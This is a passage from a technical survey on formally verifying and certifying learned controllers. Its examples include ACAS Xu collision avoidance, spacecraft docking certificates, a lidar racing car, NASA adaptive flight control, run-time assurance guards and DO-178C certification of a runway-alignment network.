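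Bak and Tran first round the state to a grid before it reaches the network. The network then gives one answer for each grid cell, and a program can find that answer by running the network once, however large the network is. The search goes backwards in time:

1. Divide all possible near misses into small sets. The first attempt had 1,267,200 of them.
2. For each set, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, given the turn that was under way.
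3. Run the networks on the grid cells in that earlier set, and discard the cells where they would have ordered a different turn.
4. Repeat with the remaining cells. If none remain, no run leads to this near miss. If the aircraft are more than 10 nautical miles apart, the program has found a complete run from a permitted start to a near miss.

The steps backwards are exact for the system with rounding, so the error doesn't build up as it does with boxes.

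The program usually found a near miss in less than a minute. Bak and Tran replayed the runs on the original networks, without rounding, and the aircraft still came too close. In one run, the aircraft is slow, and the turn comes too late even though the networks command it as soon as the intruder comes into range. In another, the aircraft is already moving away from the path of an intruder behind it, and the networks turn it back into that path.

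A third run lasts 159 seconds. A few seconds before the near miss, the advice switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn, just as the angle to the intruder passes from −180 to +180 degrees. These angles represent the same direction but are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the failure.

They also compared their backward search with random testing, using 100 batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters for each of two cases. When the aircraft flew at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 near misses on average. When their altitudes were converging, the average was 0.07, so at least 93% of the batches contained none. In the converging case, the fastest aircraft in any failure found by random testing flew at 343 feet per second, while the backward search found a failure at 964 feet per second.

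Bak and Tran proved safety for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. It applies only to networks with rounded inputs, so an aircraft would have to include the rounding step to be covered. The proof also checks the distance between aircraft only once a second, and two aircraft approaching each other at 2,400 feet per second can cross the whole 1,000-foot danger zone between checks. Bak and Tran note that known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

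### Turning a policy into a Markov chain

In a random environment, engineers usually want to know how likely an unsafe state is. Gross and Spieker answer this by combining the policy and the environment model into a Markov chain, which gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state and leaves no actions to choose. If the policy picks action a in state s with probability π(a | s), the chain's probabilities are

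P_π(s, s′) = the sum over a of π(a | s) × P(s, a, s′)

Suppose the can-collecting robot recharges with probability 0.9 and searches with probability 0.1 when its charge is low. A search on low charge flattens the battery with probability 0.3. The chain then moves from low to flat with probability 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, stays at low with probability 0.07, and moves to high with probability 0.9. When its charge is high, the robot always searches, which leaves the battery low with probability 0.2.

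A model checker turns the question into equations. Let p be the probability that the battery goes flat before the robot recharges, starting from low charge. Then p = 0.03 + 0.07p, which gives p ≈ 3.2%. A similar calculation shows that a robot starting on high charge has a 41% chance of a flat battery within 100 steps, and that without a time limit the probability is 1.

A common shortcut keeps only the most likely action in each state. The robot would then always recharge when its charge was low, and the checker would calculate a probability of 0. Gross and Spieker found the same discrepancy in a simplified version of the video game *Crazy Climber*, where the player has to avoid falling objects. The probability of a collision was 0 with the shortcut and 1 with all the policy's actions. Their question had no time limit, so even a small recurring risk would produce a probability of 1. In two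 other games, the shortcut produced the same results as the full method. The right model depends on whether the deployed system picks actions at random or always takes the most likely one.

The method works for networks of any size because it only needs their outputs, but the number of states limits it. In a grid world with two moving obstacles, including every possible action increased the number of states from 625 to 15,625 and the time from 1.5 seconds to 22 minutes. A temporal-logic requirement can add more states, since the checker also has to track the current state of the formula's automaton. The system's states and actions must be discrete, so engineers have to simplify a continuous system first, and the result also depends on that simplification.

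### A certificate for the braking car

Certificate methods prove a property of one step and use induction to extend it to the whole run. They need a function that assigns a number to every state. For the braking car, a suitable barrier function is

B = v²/(2a) − gap

This is the distance the car needs to stop minus the distance it has. If B is positive, the car can no longer stop in time. The barrier function proves safety if it meets three conditions:

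- B ≤ 0 in every initial state.
- B > 0 in every unsafe state.
- If B ≤ 0 now, then B ≤ 0 after the policy's next action.

A run therefore starts with B at or below zero and stays there, and no unsafe state has such a value.

A car that starts at 10 metres per second, 40 metres from the wall, has B = 25 − 40 = −15, which meets the first condition. The second holds because a collision means a negative gap, which makes B positive at any speed. For the third, consider what happens under full braking. The speed falls at rate a and the gap shrinks at rate v, so

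dB/dt = (v/a) × (−a) + v = 0

B stays constant while the car brakes, so a car that begins braking with B ≤ 0 stops in time.

The policy still has to brake early enough. Suppose it makes a decision every 0.1 seconds and can accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared. Accelerating fully for one step from 10 metres per second adds 1.01 metres to the stopping distance and shortens the gap by the same amount, so B rises by 2.02. At this speed, a policy that brakes fully whenever B is above −2.02 meets the third condition.

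The policy with the 5-metre rule lets B rise above zero. At 10 metres per second and 25.5 metres from the wall, B is −0.5. If the car keeps its speed for one more step, the gap falls to 24.5 metres and B rises to 0.5. A verifier would report this step as a counterexample, even though the car is still almost 20 metres from where the 5-metre rule applies.

Checking the third condition involves only one decision and one step of the environment model, so it is much easier than checking a long run. Finding the function is the hard part. Here it comes from school physics, but for most systems nobody knows a formula.

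### Learning a certificate for a spacecraft

In *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024), Mandal, Amir and colleagues trained a second neural network to serve as the certificate. Their test case is a 12-kilogram spacecraft that must dock with another in two dimensions. Its speed limit falls as it approaches, and is about 0.22 metres per second at a distance of 10 metres.

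Ordinary reinforcement learning produced policies that docked reliably but often broke the speed limit. The researchers simulated 4,000 runs for each of several network sizes. A policy with two layers of 16 nodes always docked but was safe in only 30% of runs. The share of safe runs was 5% with 32 nodes per layer, 100% with 64, and 92% with 200.

The certificate V has to prove that the spacecraft arrives as well as that it stays safe. A Lyapunov function proves arrival by decreasing along every run, and V combines this idea with a barrier. For some numbers α > β and ε > 0, the conditions are:

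- V ≤ β in every initial state.
- V ≥ α in every unsafe state.
- From any state outside the goal with V ≤ β, the next step lowers V by at least ε.

V has a lowest possible value, so it can't fall forever, and the spacecraft must reach the goal. V never rises above β on the way, so the spacecraft never enters an unsafe state.

This proves that the spacecraft will dock, but not that it will dock soon. The number of steps is at most (β − V_min)/ε, where V_min is the lowest value of V. Mandal and colleagues used β = 1 and ε = 10^-7. If V_min were −10, for example, the proof would allow 110 million steps. In the simulations, policies with at least 16 nodes per layer took 50 to 60 steps on average.

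The researchers trained the policy and the certificate together until no sampled state violated the conditions. The verifier Marabou then searched all the states for violations. Whenever it found one, they added nearby states to the training data and trained again. Proving something about an existing policy is harder, because that policy wasn't trained to make the proof possible.

The final search is essential because, as Manganaris and colleagues note, a certificate trained only on samples may violate its conditions elsewhere, either because the samples missed a region or because the chosen network can't represent a valid certificate. Marzari and colleagues add that learned certificates shift the verification burden to the certificate, which is itself a network that needs verifying.

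In its basic form, the method succeeded in only one of 25 attempts, each limited to 12 hours. Setting V's values by hand in the goal and the unsafe states made training easier. The method then worked for starting positions up to 3 metres from the target in each direction, though only two of five attempts succeeded with the full 3-metre range.

Mandal and colleagues went further by chaining certificates. Each policy brings the spacecraft into a region where the next policy has a certificate, until the last policy brings it to the target. With five stages, they covered starting positions up to 11 metres away in each direction, in about 5.7 hours counting only the fastest attempt at each stage. In the original task, the spacecraft starts up to 150 metres away.

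#### Other methods on the same task

A companion paper, *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (Mandal, Newell and colleagues, 2024), applied k-induction to the docking task. This method extends the one-step condition to k steps, which helps when a measure of progress can get worse before it gets better. Distance to the target is such a measure, because the spacecraft sometimes moves away before approaching.

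The researchers proved that within 12 steps, either the spacecraft's distance from the target or its speed decreases. Speed can't decrease forever, so the spacecraft must eventually move closer. The proof divided a region 50 metres wide into 71 parts, and the hardest part took 72 minutes. It succeeded only after the researchers changed the reward and reduced the network's layers from 256 nodes to 20, because the original policy sometimes flew away from the target for many steps before turning round.

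The proof doesn't cover the speed limit. It also doesn't show that the spacecraft keeps getting closer until it docks, which Mandal and colleagues left to future work. They checked only states inside the region, so a complete argument would also have to show that the spacecraft stays inside it.

Reachability analysis failed on this task. In one attempt, the researchers divided the states into cells and connected one cell to another whenever some state in the first could lead to the second. A chain of these connections can form a route that no spacecraft can follow. For example, one state in cell A may lead to cell B, and a different state in B may lead to cell C, even though no spacecraft that starts in A reaches C. The method found false loops and escape routes of this kind, and using smaller cells did not remove them.

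### A verified racing car in a real hallway

In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) tested verified policies on a small physical racing car that drives through hallways with right-angled corners at up to 2.4 metres per second. Its only sensor is a lidar, which measures distances along laser rays. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning sets the steering angle ten times a second.

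The researchers used Verisig, a reachability tool, to check whether the car always stays at least 0.3 metres from the walls during a 7-second run, which is long enough to take one corner. This had to hold for every starting position in a range 20 centimetres wide. They split the range into slices of 0.5 centimetres or less to limit the error.

Verisig verified ten of the twelve networks that used 21 rays. For one of the two networks that used 41 rays, it verified 98 of 100 slices, and the researchers stopped the runs on the other two slices after 24 hours. It did not verify the second 41-ray network or either of the two networks that used 61 rays, which is still far fewer than the 1,081 rays in a full scan.

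Rays slow verification because a ray near a corner may hit either of two walls, depending on the car's exact position. The verifier has to follow both possibilities, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of rays. Only about a tenth of the time went on the network itself and the rest on modelling the car and the hallway, so faster network verifiers alone would help little.

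The researchers then drove the real car ten times with each of the twelve 21-ray networks in each of two settings. In one they had covered most of the reflective surfaces, and in the other they left the hallway as it was. Adding up their results gives the following totals:

| Networks | Runs in each setting | No crash, surfaces covered | No crash, unmodified hallway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 verified | 100 | 90 | 64 |
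| 2 not verified | 20 | 19 | 8 |

Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification correlates strongly with safe behaviour when the surroundings resemble the model. The totals don't really support this, since the two unverified networks did slightly better than the verified ones in the covered hallway. Two networks are too few for a firm comparison either way. But verified networks still crashed, even in the setting that most resembled the model.

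In the unmodified hallway, one verified network crashed in all ten runs. Shiny surfaces deflected some laser rays, so the lidar reported open space where there was a wall. The model didn't include such faults. When the researchers removed five rays near the corner in simulation, the same network crashed in 76% of runs. They tried to train networks that could cope with missing rays but failed.

The size of the slices may be more informative than the verification result. The seven networks that Verisig could verify in 0.5-centimetre slices avoided a crash in 74% of their runs in the unmodified hallway, compared with 40% for the three that needed smaller slices. Needing small slices suggests that a network reacts strongly to small changes in its input, which could also make it less tolerant of sensor faults. However, six of the seven were trained with the same algorithm, which could explain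 the difference.

### When the environment model is wrong

All of these methods assume that the environment model is right. The barrier function for the braking car relies on the brakes delivering 2 metres per second squared. If a wet road reduces this to 1.5, a car that starts braking at 10 metres per second with exactly 25 metres left will hit the wall at 5 metres per second, despite the proof.

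Engineers can allow for this by proving safety for a range of models. If the brakes deliver at least 1.5, engineers can put a = 1.5 in the barrier function, and the car then has to start braking 33 metres from the wall instead of 25. The wider the range, the earlier the car has to brake. If the range includes an icy road with braking of 0.5, the car has to start braking 100 metres from the wall. Someone also has to justify the lower limit with measurements.

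Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, applies this idea to disturbances that vary over time. It assumes the worst disturbance within stated limits at every moment and calculates the states from which the controller can still avoid the unsafe set. The traditional version calculates these states on a grid, so it works only for systems with few dimensions. Manganaris and colleagues describe newer versions that train a neural network to approximate the answer. These handle larger systems, but the approximation needs a further check before it counts as a proof.

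An idealised model weakens a proof more than it weakens a counterexample. Bak and Tran gave the ACAS Xu networks perfect sensors and an intruder that never turns, and the aircraft still came too close, which is strong evidence of a fault in the networks. Their proof for fast aircraft uses the same assumptions, so it may not hold in real flight, where intruders turn and pilots take time to respond.

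Comparing the model with measurements helps only if the measurements include the conditions that cause failures. Ivanov and colleagues found that their lidar model was accurate to within 5 centimetres for more than 90% of undeflected rays. Their comparison left out the rays that surfaces had deflected, which caused the crashes.

Marzari and colleagues reported in 2026 that most methods still assume the dynamics are known or accurately approximated. They consider it an open question whether a guarantee should apply to the policy, to the policy in one environment, or to a set of possible environments.

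### Policies with memory

Most of these methods assume that the policy's action depends only on the current state, but a policy often needs memory when its sensors reveal only part of the situation. A car, for example, may have to remember a cyclist who has just disappeared behind a van.

A small, explicit memory makes verification only a little harder. The ACAS Xu networks use the previous advisory, and Bak and Tran tried all five possibilities at every step. A recurrent neural network is harder to verify. Its memory is a list of numbers called the hidden state, which it updates after every observation.

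Marzari and colleagues define the verification problem as deciding, for a given observation o and set of unsafe actions, whether some real history could produce a hidden state h that makes the policy choose an unsafe action. The difficulty is describing which hidden states are possible.

Suppose a memory holds two numbers, the count of the last ten readings that showed an obstacle and the count that didn't. They always add up to ten. A verifier that gives each number a separate range from 0 to 10 will also include impossible combinations, such as 0 and 0, and may report a violation that no history could cause. Real hidden states can have hundreds of numbers, related in ways that nobody knows.

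Researchers have tried converting the network into a machine with finitely many memory states, and following the possible hidden states forward with a known environment model. Marzari and colleagues note that the computation these approaches require can grow exponentially with the size of the memory or the length of the run. Transformers present a similar problem, because they process a history of varying length directly.

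### Teams of agents

Agents that are each safe alone can be unsafe together. Suppose two aircraft approach each other, and a verifier has proved that each one avoids any intruder that flies straight. If one turns to its own left and the other to its own right, they may turn towards the same side and collide. Both proofs are correct, but they don't cover this case because each assumes that the intruder doesn't react.

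Checking the whole team at once avoids this mistake but quickly becomes impractical as agents are added. Five agents with 1,000 possible states each have 10^15 combinations of states. Marzari and colleagues define a version of the problem for cooperative teams in which a violation occurs as soon as one agent can choose an unsafe action, so a verifier can check the agents separately and in parallel. Marzari and colleagues do not establish when separate checks are enough to guarantee the team's safety.

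One possible solution is to give each agent a contract that states what it guarantees and what it assumes about the others. Each of the two aircraft could guarantee to turn only right, assuming the other does the same. A verifier would check each aircraft against its own contract, then check that two aircraft obeying these contracts stay apart. The second check involves the contracts rather than the networks, so it can be much simpler. Manganaris and colleagues cite several recent studies of such contracts, but report that nobody has yet applied them to learned policies at the scale that practical robots require.

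## Systems that keep learning, and run-time monitors

Each update to an online learner changes its weights, so a proof about the old weights may not hold for the new ones. Engineers can check every update before it takes effect. Alternatively, they can leave the learner unverified and add a guard, a simpler program that blocks the learner's actions or takes over control near danger. They then prove that the guard keeps the system safe whatever the learner does.

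NASA has faced this problem on piloted aircraft. Its adaptive flight controllers change their own weights in flight and have a long record of tests. They learn from the difference between the aircraft's intended and actual motion, not from a reward, so they aren't strictly reinforcement learners.

### NASA's learning flight controllers

A flight controller turns the pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces, and numbers called gains set how strongly it reacts. *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* (Jacklin, 2008) describes the usual way to adapt the gains, called gain scheduling. Engineers work out a set of gains for each of many flight conditions, and the computer selects the set that fits the current speed and altitude. Each set is fixed, so engineers can test it in the condition they chose it for. But they can't prepare a set for every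 way a wing or tail might break, so NASA wanted controllers that find their own gains.

Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, report tests of such a controller on a modified F-15 fighter. The flight computer simulated a jam by holding the left stabilator still. The two stabilators are movable tail surfaces that provide most of the pitch and roll control. With one stuck, a pitch command produced only half the expected pitching moment and also made the aircraft roll.

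A neural network added corrections to a conventional controller. Each correction was a weighted sum of the network's inputs, and 80 times a second the system changed each weight w by

change in w = −G × (error × input + damping) × 0.0125 s

where G sets the speed of learning and the damping term pulls the weight back towards zero. The engineers also put limits on the weights and added a "dead zone", a threshold below which errors didn't change the weights at all. They set it at 120% of the errors they had observed in moderately aggressive simulated manoeuvres, so that the network would not keep adapting to small errors.

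Two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on the Cooper–Harper scale, where 1 is best, 10 is worst and anything below 4 is satisfactory. These are their ratings for holding a precise position:

| Stabilator stuck at | Pilot | Without learning | With learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal position | A | 5, later 3 | 3 |
| Normal position | B | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
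| −2 degrees | A | 3 | 2 |
| −2 degrees | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| −4 degrees | A | 3 | 3 |
| −4 degrees | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

The network's learning brought no consistent improvement. It helped Pilot A in the −2 degree case, where the aircraft felt more responsive and the network cut the unwanted roll by about 30%. Pilot A's first two ratings also show that the pilot was learning, because the failure was the same both times and Pilot A had got used to it by the second flight.

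The two ratings of 7 came from pilot-induced oscillation, in which a pilot's corrections keep an unwanted motion going. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the problem to a weight that fed the aircraft's roll into its pitch control. In their model of the aircraft, changing a second weight from −0.15 to −0.50 cancelled the effect and restored a normal roll response. In flight, that second weight hardly changed, because the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone that the engineers had added to make learning safer, even while the aircraft was oscillating.

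NASA then tried simpler designs on a modified F/A-18. Hanson, Schaefer and colleagues compared three of them in *Handling Qualities Evaluations of Low Complexity Model Reference Adaptive Controllers*. The simplest effectively had one adjustable number for pitch and one for roll. After simulated failures, all three followed commands more accurately than the conventional controller. They were also supposed to "do no harm" to a healthy aircraft, but the most complex one missed this goal because it made the nose bob when the pilot tried to bring a target into the sight.

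The second design caused a severe oscillation during a simulated loss of roll damping. Its adjustable roll number had already reached the value that cancelled the failure when the wingtip vortex of the aircraft ahead added a steady bias to the roll error. Within a few seconds, the learning rule drove the number towards zero, which brought the failure back, and then to the opposite of the correct value, which doubled the failure's effect. By then, an earlier proof that the controller was stable would no longer have applied.

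### Jacklin's gaps

Jacklin reviewed 25 topics that DO-178B, then the current guideline for aircraft software, asks developers to document. Six of them are harder for adaptive controllers: the performance requirements, the software requirements, the verification plan, the test cases, the life-cycle data and the plan for certification. Some developers argued that existing methods could satisfy all 25. Jacklin replied that anyone can write the documents, but DO-178B has no measure of whether they are adequate, and there was no certified adaptive controller to compare them with.

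Ten years later, Nguyen (2018), in *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems*, listed five gaps based on Jacklin's analysis:

- **Requirements.** Engineers specify a conventional controller partly by its margins, such as how far its gain can rise before the aircraft becomes unstable. These margins lose their meaning when the gains keep changing.
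- **Stability.** The usual proofs need a model of the aircraft, which damage can make wrong. They also show that the aircraft will eventually settle, but not how soon or how close it is to instability.
- **Simulation.** There are no standard benchmarks, so regulators can't easily judge whether a simulation is good enough.
- **Monitoring.** Tools can watch a controller in flight, but engineers have to know what to monitor and what the readings imply.
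- **A certification plan.** Nobody has an approved example to follow.

No adaptive flight control software had been certified for commercial airspace by then. Nguyen also warned that "incorrect learning is worse than no learning at all".

A controller can start to learn incorrectly because it is working well. *Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools* (Jacklin, 2006) explains that its errors become so small that sensor noise dominates them, and the learner starts fitting its weights to the noise. To prevent this, engineers can add small deliberate disturbances, which make the control slightly worse, or switch learning off when errors are small. The F-15's dead zone was a version of the second remedy, and the oscillations are an example of the problems it can cause.

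Adaptive control has gone further at NASA, which approves its own rockets. *Full Scale Advanced Systems Testbed (FAST)* (Miller, 2014) describes six F/A-18 flights that tested the adaptive controller of the Space Launch System, using the same source code as the rocket's prototype flight software. The controller adjusts a gain and is meant to leave the conventional design alone when nothing is wrong. The flights met their objectives and exposed several software bugs and a conflict with human pilots. When a pilot steered vigorously to get a stronger response, the algorithm treated the inputs as an unwanted vibration and weakened the response. *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control* (VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues, 2023) follows the controller to the rocket's first mission, Artemis I.

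### Checking every update

Van Wesel and Goodloe's induction argument requires a checker to approve every change. For a network, the checker may have to repeat the whole proof each time, and there is rarely time for that. The weights in the F-15's network changed every 0.0125 seconds. The 2026 verification competition allowed 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu problem, long enough for 9,280 such changes.

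Engineers can let a copy of the policy learn in the background, verify the copy, and install it only if it passes. The policy in use stays fixed between installations. This suits slow changes such as wear, but it is too slow for sudden ones, such as an aircraft losing part of its tail.

They can also do the checking in advance, by limiting the weights and proving the property for every value within the limits. Suppose a car is x metres from the centre of its lane, and at each step the controller corrects k times the offset:

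new x = (1 − k) x

If the program keeps k between 0.5 and 1.5, then 1 − k lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and the offset at least halves at every step, even if the learner changes k each time. Without the limits, the learner might reach k = 2.1, and the car would swing from side to side with an offset that grew by 10% per step.

Real aircraft have many interacting variables, and switching between settings that are each stable can itself cause instability, so the proof has to cover the switching as well as the settings. Nguyen adds that limiting a controller's adjustable parameters makes it more robust but less accurate at following commands. On the F-15, one of the pitch weights reached its limit, and Bosworth and Williams-Hayes suspect that a wider limit would have improved pitch control.

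### Putting a guard around the learner

The best-known guard is the simplex architecture, which Rushby, in *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, credits to the computer scientist Lui Sha. It has four parts:

- an advanced controller, which nobody has verified and which may be a learner
- a monitor that checks the state of the system at regular intervals
- a switching condition, which says in which states the advanced controller may stay in charge
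- a backup controller, which is simpler and trusted, and takes over when the condition fails.

The F/A-18 flights relied on a similar arrangement. The experimental controllers had full authority over the control surfaces, while the production flight computer checked that the aircraft stayed within a protected range of flight conditions. Hanson and colleagues conducted the flights at 240 knots, too slow for any unexpected combination of control surface movements to overload the structure, and at 25,000 feet, which gave the pilot room to recover.

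Slagel, White and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, worked out at NASA's Langley Research Center what engineers have to prove about such a system. They used PVS, an interactive theorem prover. Let S be the safety property, M the switching condition, and G a condition that describes the states from which the backup can recover. The system always satisfies S if three things are true:

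1. At the start, S holds, and so does M or G.
2. If the advanced controller starts from a safe state, then S still holds whenever the monitor next checks, and at every moment before that. If M has failed by then, G holds.
3. From any state where G holds, the backup maintains S for as long as it runs.

The second condition requires the monitor to detect trouble early enough, and the third requires the backup to recover from every state in which it may have to take over.

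The longer the time between checks, the earlier the backup has to take over. The car from the last section brakes at 2 metres per second squared and needs 25 metres to stop from 10 metres per second. Its advanced controller can also accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. In the worst case, the controller passes a check and then accelerates fully until the next one. If the checks are one second apart, the car covers 11 metres between them and reaches 12 metres per second, from which it needs 36 metres to stop. The backup therefore has to take over with 11 + 36 = 47 metres left.

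| Time between checks | Distance from the wall at which the backup must take over |
|---|---|
| Continuous | 25 m |
| 0.1 s | 27 m |
| 0.5 s | 35.5 m |
| 1 s | 47 m |
| 2 s | 73 m |

In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS* (2024), the Langley team applied the method to drones. In one example, two drones fly towards each other along the same line, as they might between tall buildings. The backup moves one of them sideways until it is a distance D from the other's path. With a sideways acceleration A, this takes √(2D/A) seconds. If τ is the time between checks and neither drone flies faster than V, the backup must take over at a distance of

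D + 2V × (τ + √(2D/A))

For D = 25 metres, A = 2 metres per second squared, V = 10 metres per second and τ = 1 second, that is 25 + 20 × (1 + 5) = 145 metres. The proof also requires τ to be less than √(2D/A), which is 5 seconds here. In a different example, where one drone follows another, Slagel and colleagues discovered a similar limit on τ only because the proof failed without it.

These proofs assume very little about the advanced controller, in this case only a speed limit and a direction of travel. They don't use its weights, so they remain valid after any number of updates. They still depend on an environment model, here one in which the oncoming drone flies straight.

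The three conditions also assume that the switch works. Engineers need separate evidence that the sensors give the monitor correct values, that a crash of the learner's software can't stop the monitor, and that the backup receives control. If the advanced controller stays in charge during a 0.4-second handover, that time counts as part of the interval between checks. If the design returns control to the learner, engineers must also prove that the backup hands over only when M holds again.

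### Reporting, blocking and taking over

Some monitors only report violations and leave the response to a pilot or another program. Copilot, which Goodloe helped to develop at NASA, generates such monitors. Engineers describe a condition on streams of values, such as a series of altitude readings, and Copilot turns the description into a C program. Other NASA tools can translate requirements in restricted English, such as "the drone shall always descend at no more than 3 metres per second", for Copilot. The generated program checks the condition at every cycle and calls a function when it finds a violation. Engineers write that function, which can record the event, warn the pilot or start the backup. The program uses a fixed amount of memory and a predictable amount of time, so it can run alongside flight software without delaying it unexpectedly.

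Unlike Copilot, the Confidence Tool, which NASA flew on the F-15, doesn't need an exact rule. It uses Bayesian statistics to estimate how well the network is working from the variance of its parameters, without knowing the correct weights. Jacklin's 2006 results show high confidence and small control errors during a simulated stabilator failure. But weights can settle at bad values. During the F-15 oscillations, the weight that should have changed hardly moved, so a measure based on variance might have missed the problem.

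A shield checks each action before the system carries it out, and replaces any it can't show to be safe. The gearbox monitor that rejects illegal shifts is a simple example. Because a shield works on single actions, the learner stays in control the rest of the time, and engineers can use the same shield during training and after deployment. The shield must permit at least one action in every state the system can reach.

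### Justified speculative control

Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, combined a shield with a check on the environment model behind it. They begin with a proof that a set of permitted actions keeps a system safe, for example that a car may accelerate only if it could still brake in time afterwards. The proof usually permits several actions in each state and doesn't say which is best, so there is something left to learn. A theorem prover then generates two monitors from the proof. The controller monitor checks whether an action is one of the permitted ones. The model monitor checks whether the last change in the system's state agrees with the equations of the model. At each step:

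1. The model monitor compares the previous state, the last action and the present state.
2. If they fit the model, the learner chooses among the permitted actions only.
3. If they don't, the learner may choose any action.
4. The system carries out the action, and the learner updates its policy.

Fulton and Platzer proved that every state the learner reaches is safe, provided the environment always behaves as the model describes. The theorem applies during and after training, and to any reinforcement learning algorithm, because it depends only on which actions the learner is allowed to choose.

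They tested the method with Q-learning on a simulated cruise control that has to follow another car. After 100,000 training steps, they ran each policy from 12,848 starting states. In the second pair of rows, the simulation also moved the cars 2 units closer together with a probability of 5%, which the model doesn't allow for.

| | Crashes | Loses the car ahead | Follows steadily |
|---|---|---|---|
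| Accurate model, with guard | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Accurate model, without guard | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| Random jolts, with guard | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| Random jolts, without guard | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The guard prevented every crash when the model was accurate, as the theorem implies. Fulton and Platzer also write that their method fell behind less often than ordinary Q-learning, but their figures show that it fell behind more often, from 96% of the starting states. The guarded policy followed the car ahead steadily from more states than the unguarded one did, but from fewer than 4% of them. The unguarded policy still crashed from 82% of the states. Neither policy was close to usable, so the experiment is better evidence about safety than about performance.

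The theorem no longer applies once the real system stops behaving like the model. The guard detects a jolt only after it has happened, when the car may already be too close to stop. It then lifts its restrictions, because actions that were safe in the model may not be safe in the real situation. Fulton and Platzer also tried rewarding the learner, while the restrictions were lifted, for returning to states that fit the model. With jolts at 50% probability, this reduced the number of starting states that led to a crash from 41 to 34. At 5%, the number fell only from 3 to 2.

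Lifting the restrictions is debatable because a false alarm from the model monitor frees the learner from rules that are still valid. In the simplex architecture, a false alarm instead reduces performance somewhat, because the backup takes over unnecessarily. Fulton and Platzer acknowledge that model monitors can give false alarms if the steps used to derive them are not exact.

### What guards can't do

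A guard needs a rule to enforce, so it can't remove Goodloe's objection that many tasks have no actionable specification.

Some systems also have no safe backup. Rushby gives the example of damaged aircraft, which motivated much of NASA's work. A conventional controller verified for an intact aircraft may be unable to fly a damaged one, so the adaptive controller would have to take over from the trusted one. Rushby thinks an automatic switch would be impossible to certify and that pilots would never use a manual one. Justified speculative control has the same difficulty because it lifts its restrictions automatically. Experience has also made engineers cautious. Rushby blames adaptive control for the crash of an X-15 rocket plane that killed its pilot.

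Rushby proposes using adaptive control to make healthy aircraft more efficient, with simple conventional controllers as protection. Because the conventional controllers would have to be safe but not efficient, they would need fewer than the 30 or so sets of gains that some aircraft have now. Miller's results suggest that adaptive control could save fuel. In six F/A-18 flights, an algorithm adjusted the control surfaces in cruise while measuring the fuel flow. It typically saved 1% to 2% of the fuel, and about 3% at best. If such an algorithm fails, the aircraft can return to its standard settings.

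Protection usually reduces performance. The car with one check per second has to give up control 47 metres from the wall, although it could stop in 25. Faster checks, better brakes and a more exact model all reduce the loss. Whether the remaining loss is acceptable depends on the task, so engineers have to measure both safety and performance. *Evaluating Runtime Monitoring for Reinforcement Learning-Based Flight Control* (Zubyk, 2026) measures both for a simulated aircraft flying between waypoints, comparing safety violations, completed missions and computing time in normal and disturbed conditions.

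A learner can also come to depend on its guard. Suppose a shield stops the can-collecting robot from searching on low charge and sends it to recharge instead. The robot never experiences a flat battery, so it continues to value searching above recharging and proposes a search each time, which the shield corrects. If someone removes the shield, the robot will search on low charge. For a similar reason, Fulton and Platzer's theorem covers a policy running without its guard only if engineers supply a safe fallback policy.

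One remedy is to train the learner as if each blocked search had drained the battery. As in the first section, two such failures are enough to make the robot prefer to recharge. The designer has to estimate what the blocked action would have led to.

A learner's dependence on the guard matters even if nobody removes the guard. Suppose the backup fails in one takeover out of 10,000. It will then fail about once in ten million flights if the learner needs a takeover once in 1,000 flights, but about once in 1,000 flights if the learner needs ten takeovers per flight. The number of takeovers is therefore worth recording and limiting.

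A shield also takes computing time, because it has to check every decision. Verification-guided shielding reduces this by using a verifier in advance to divide the possible inputs into safe and potentially unsafe regions, and then running the shield only in the potentially unsafe ones. If a policy takes 1 millisecond per decision, its shield takes 20, and a tenth of the decisions fall in the potentially unsafe regions, the average time drops from 21 milliseconds to 3. Decisions in those regions still take 21 milliseconds, and a real-time system has to allow for that.

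## What certification requires of a learned component

A guard can limit the harm a learner does, but a regulator still has to judge whether the evidence for the whole system is enough to certify it. Evidence that is enough for one use may be far too little for another. A program that breaks the wind limits in a few per cent of cases might be acceptable if it only suggests runways to a controller, who can reject them, but that failure rate would be unacceptable in a program that steers an airliner.

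For ordinary software, regulators can rely on DO-178C, which lists objectives for each software level. They trust the list largely because software developed this way has a good safety record. Learned components have no such record and can't meet some of the objectives.

### A network that finds the runway centreline

In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), mostly from GE Aerospace, examined a hypothetical example for the FAA. The example is a system that keeps an aircraft in the middle of the runway after touchdown. It has three cameras, each with its own neural network that estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between the two. A flight management system compares the three sets of estimates and sends steering commands to the autopilot. The system belongs to level A because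 a failure could be catastrophic.

The network is small, with 2,290 adjustable numbers (2,256 weights and 34 constants). It receives a greyscale image of 8 × 16 pixels, which passes through layers of 16, 8 and 8 nodes to the two outputs. The adjustable numbers were set by supervised learning, which uses examples labelled with the right answer. The same problems with DO-178C would arise for a frozen policy trained by reinforcement learning, because the objectives below concern the finished program.

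A hand-written version of this function might find the bright pixels of the centreline, fit a straight line to them and calculate the angle from the slope.

| DO-178C asks for | Hand-written program | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Low-level requirements, detailed enough to write code from | One for each step, such as fitting the line | None below the network as a whole |
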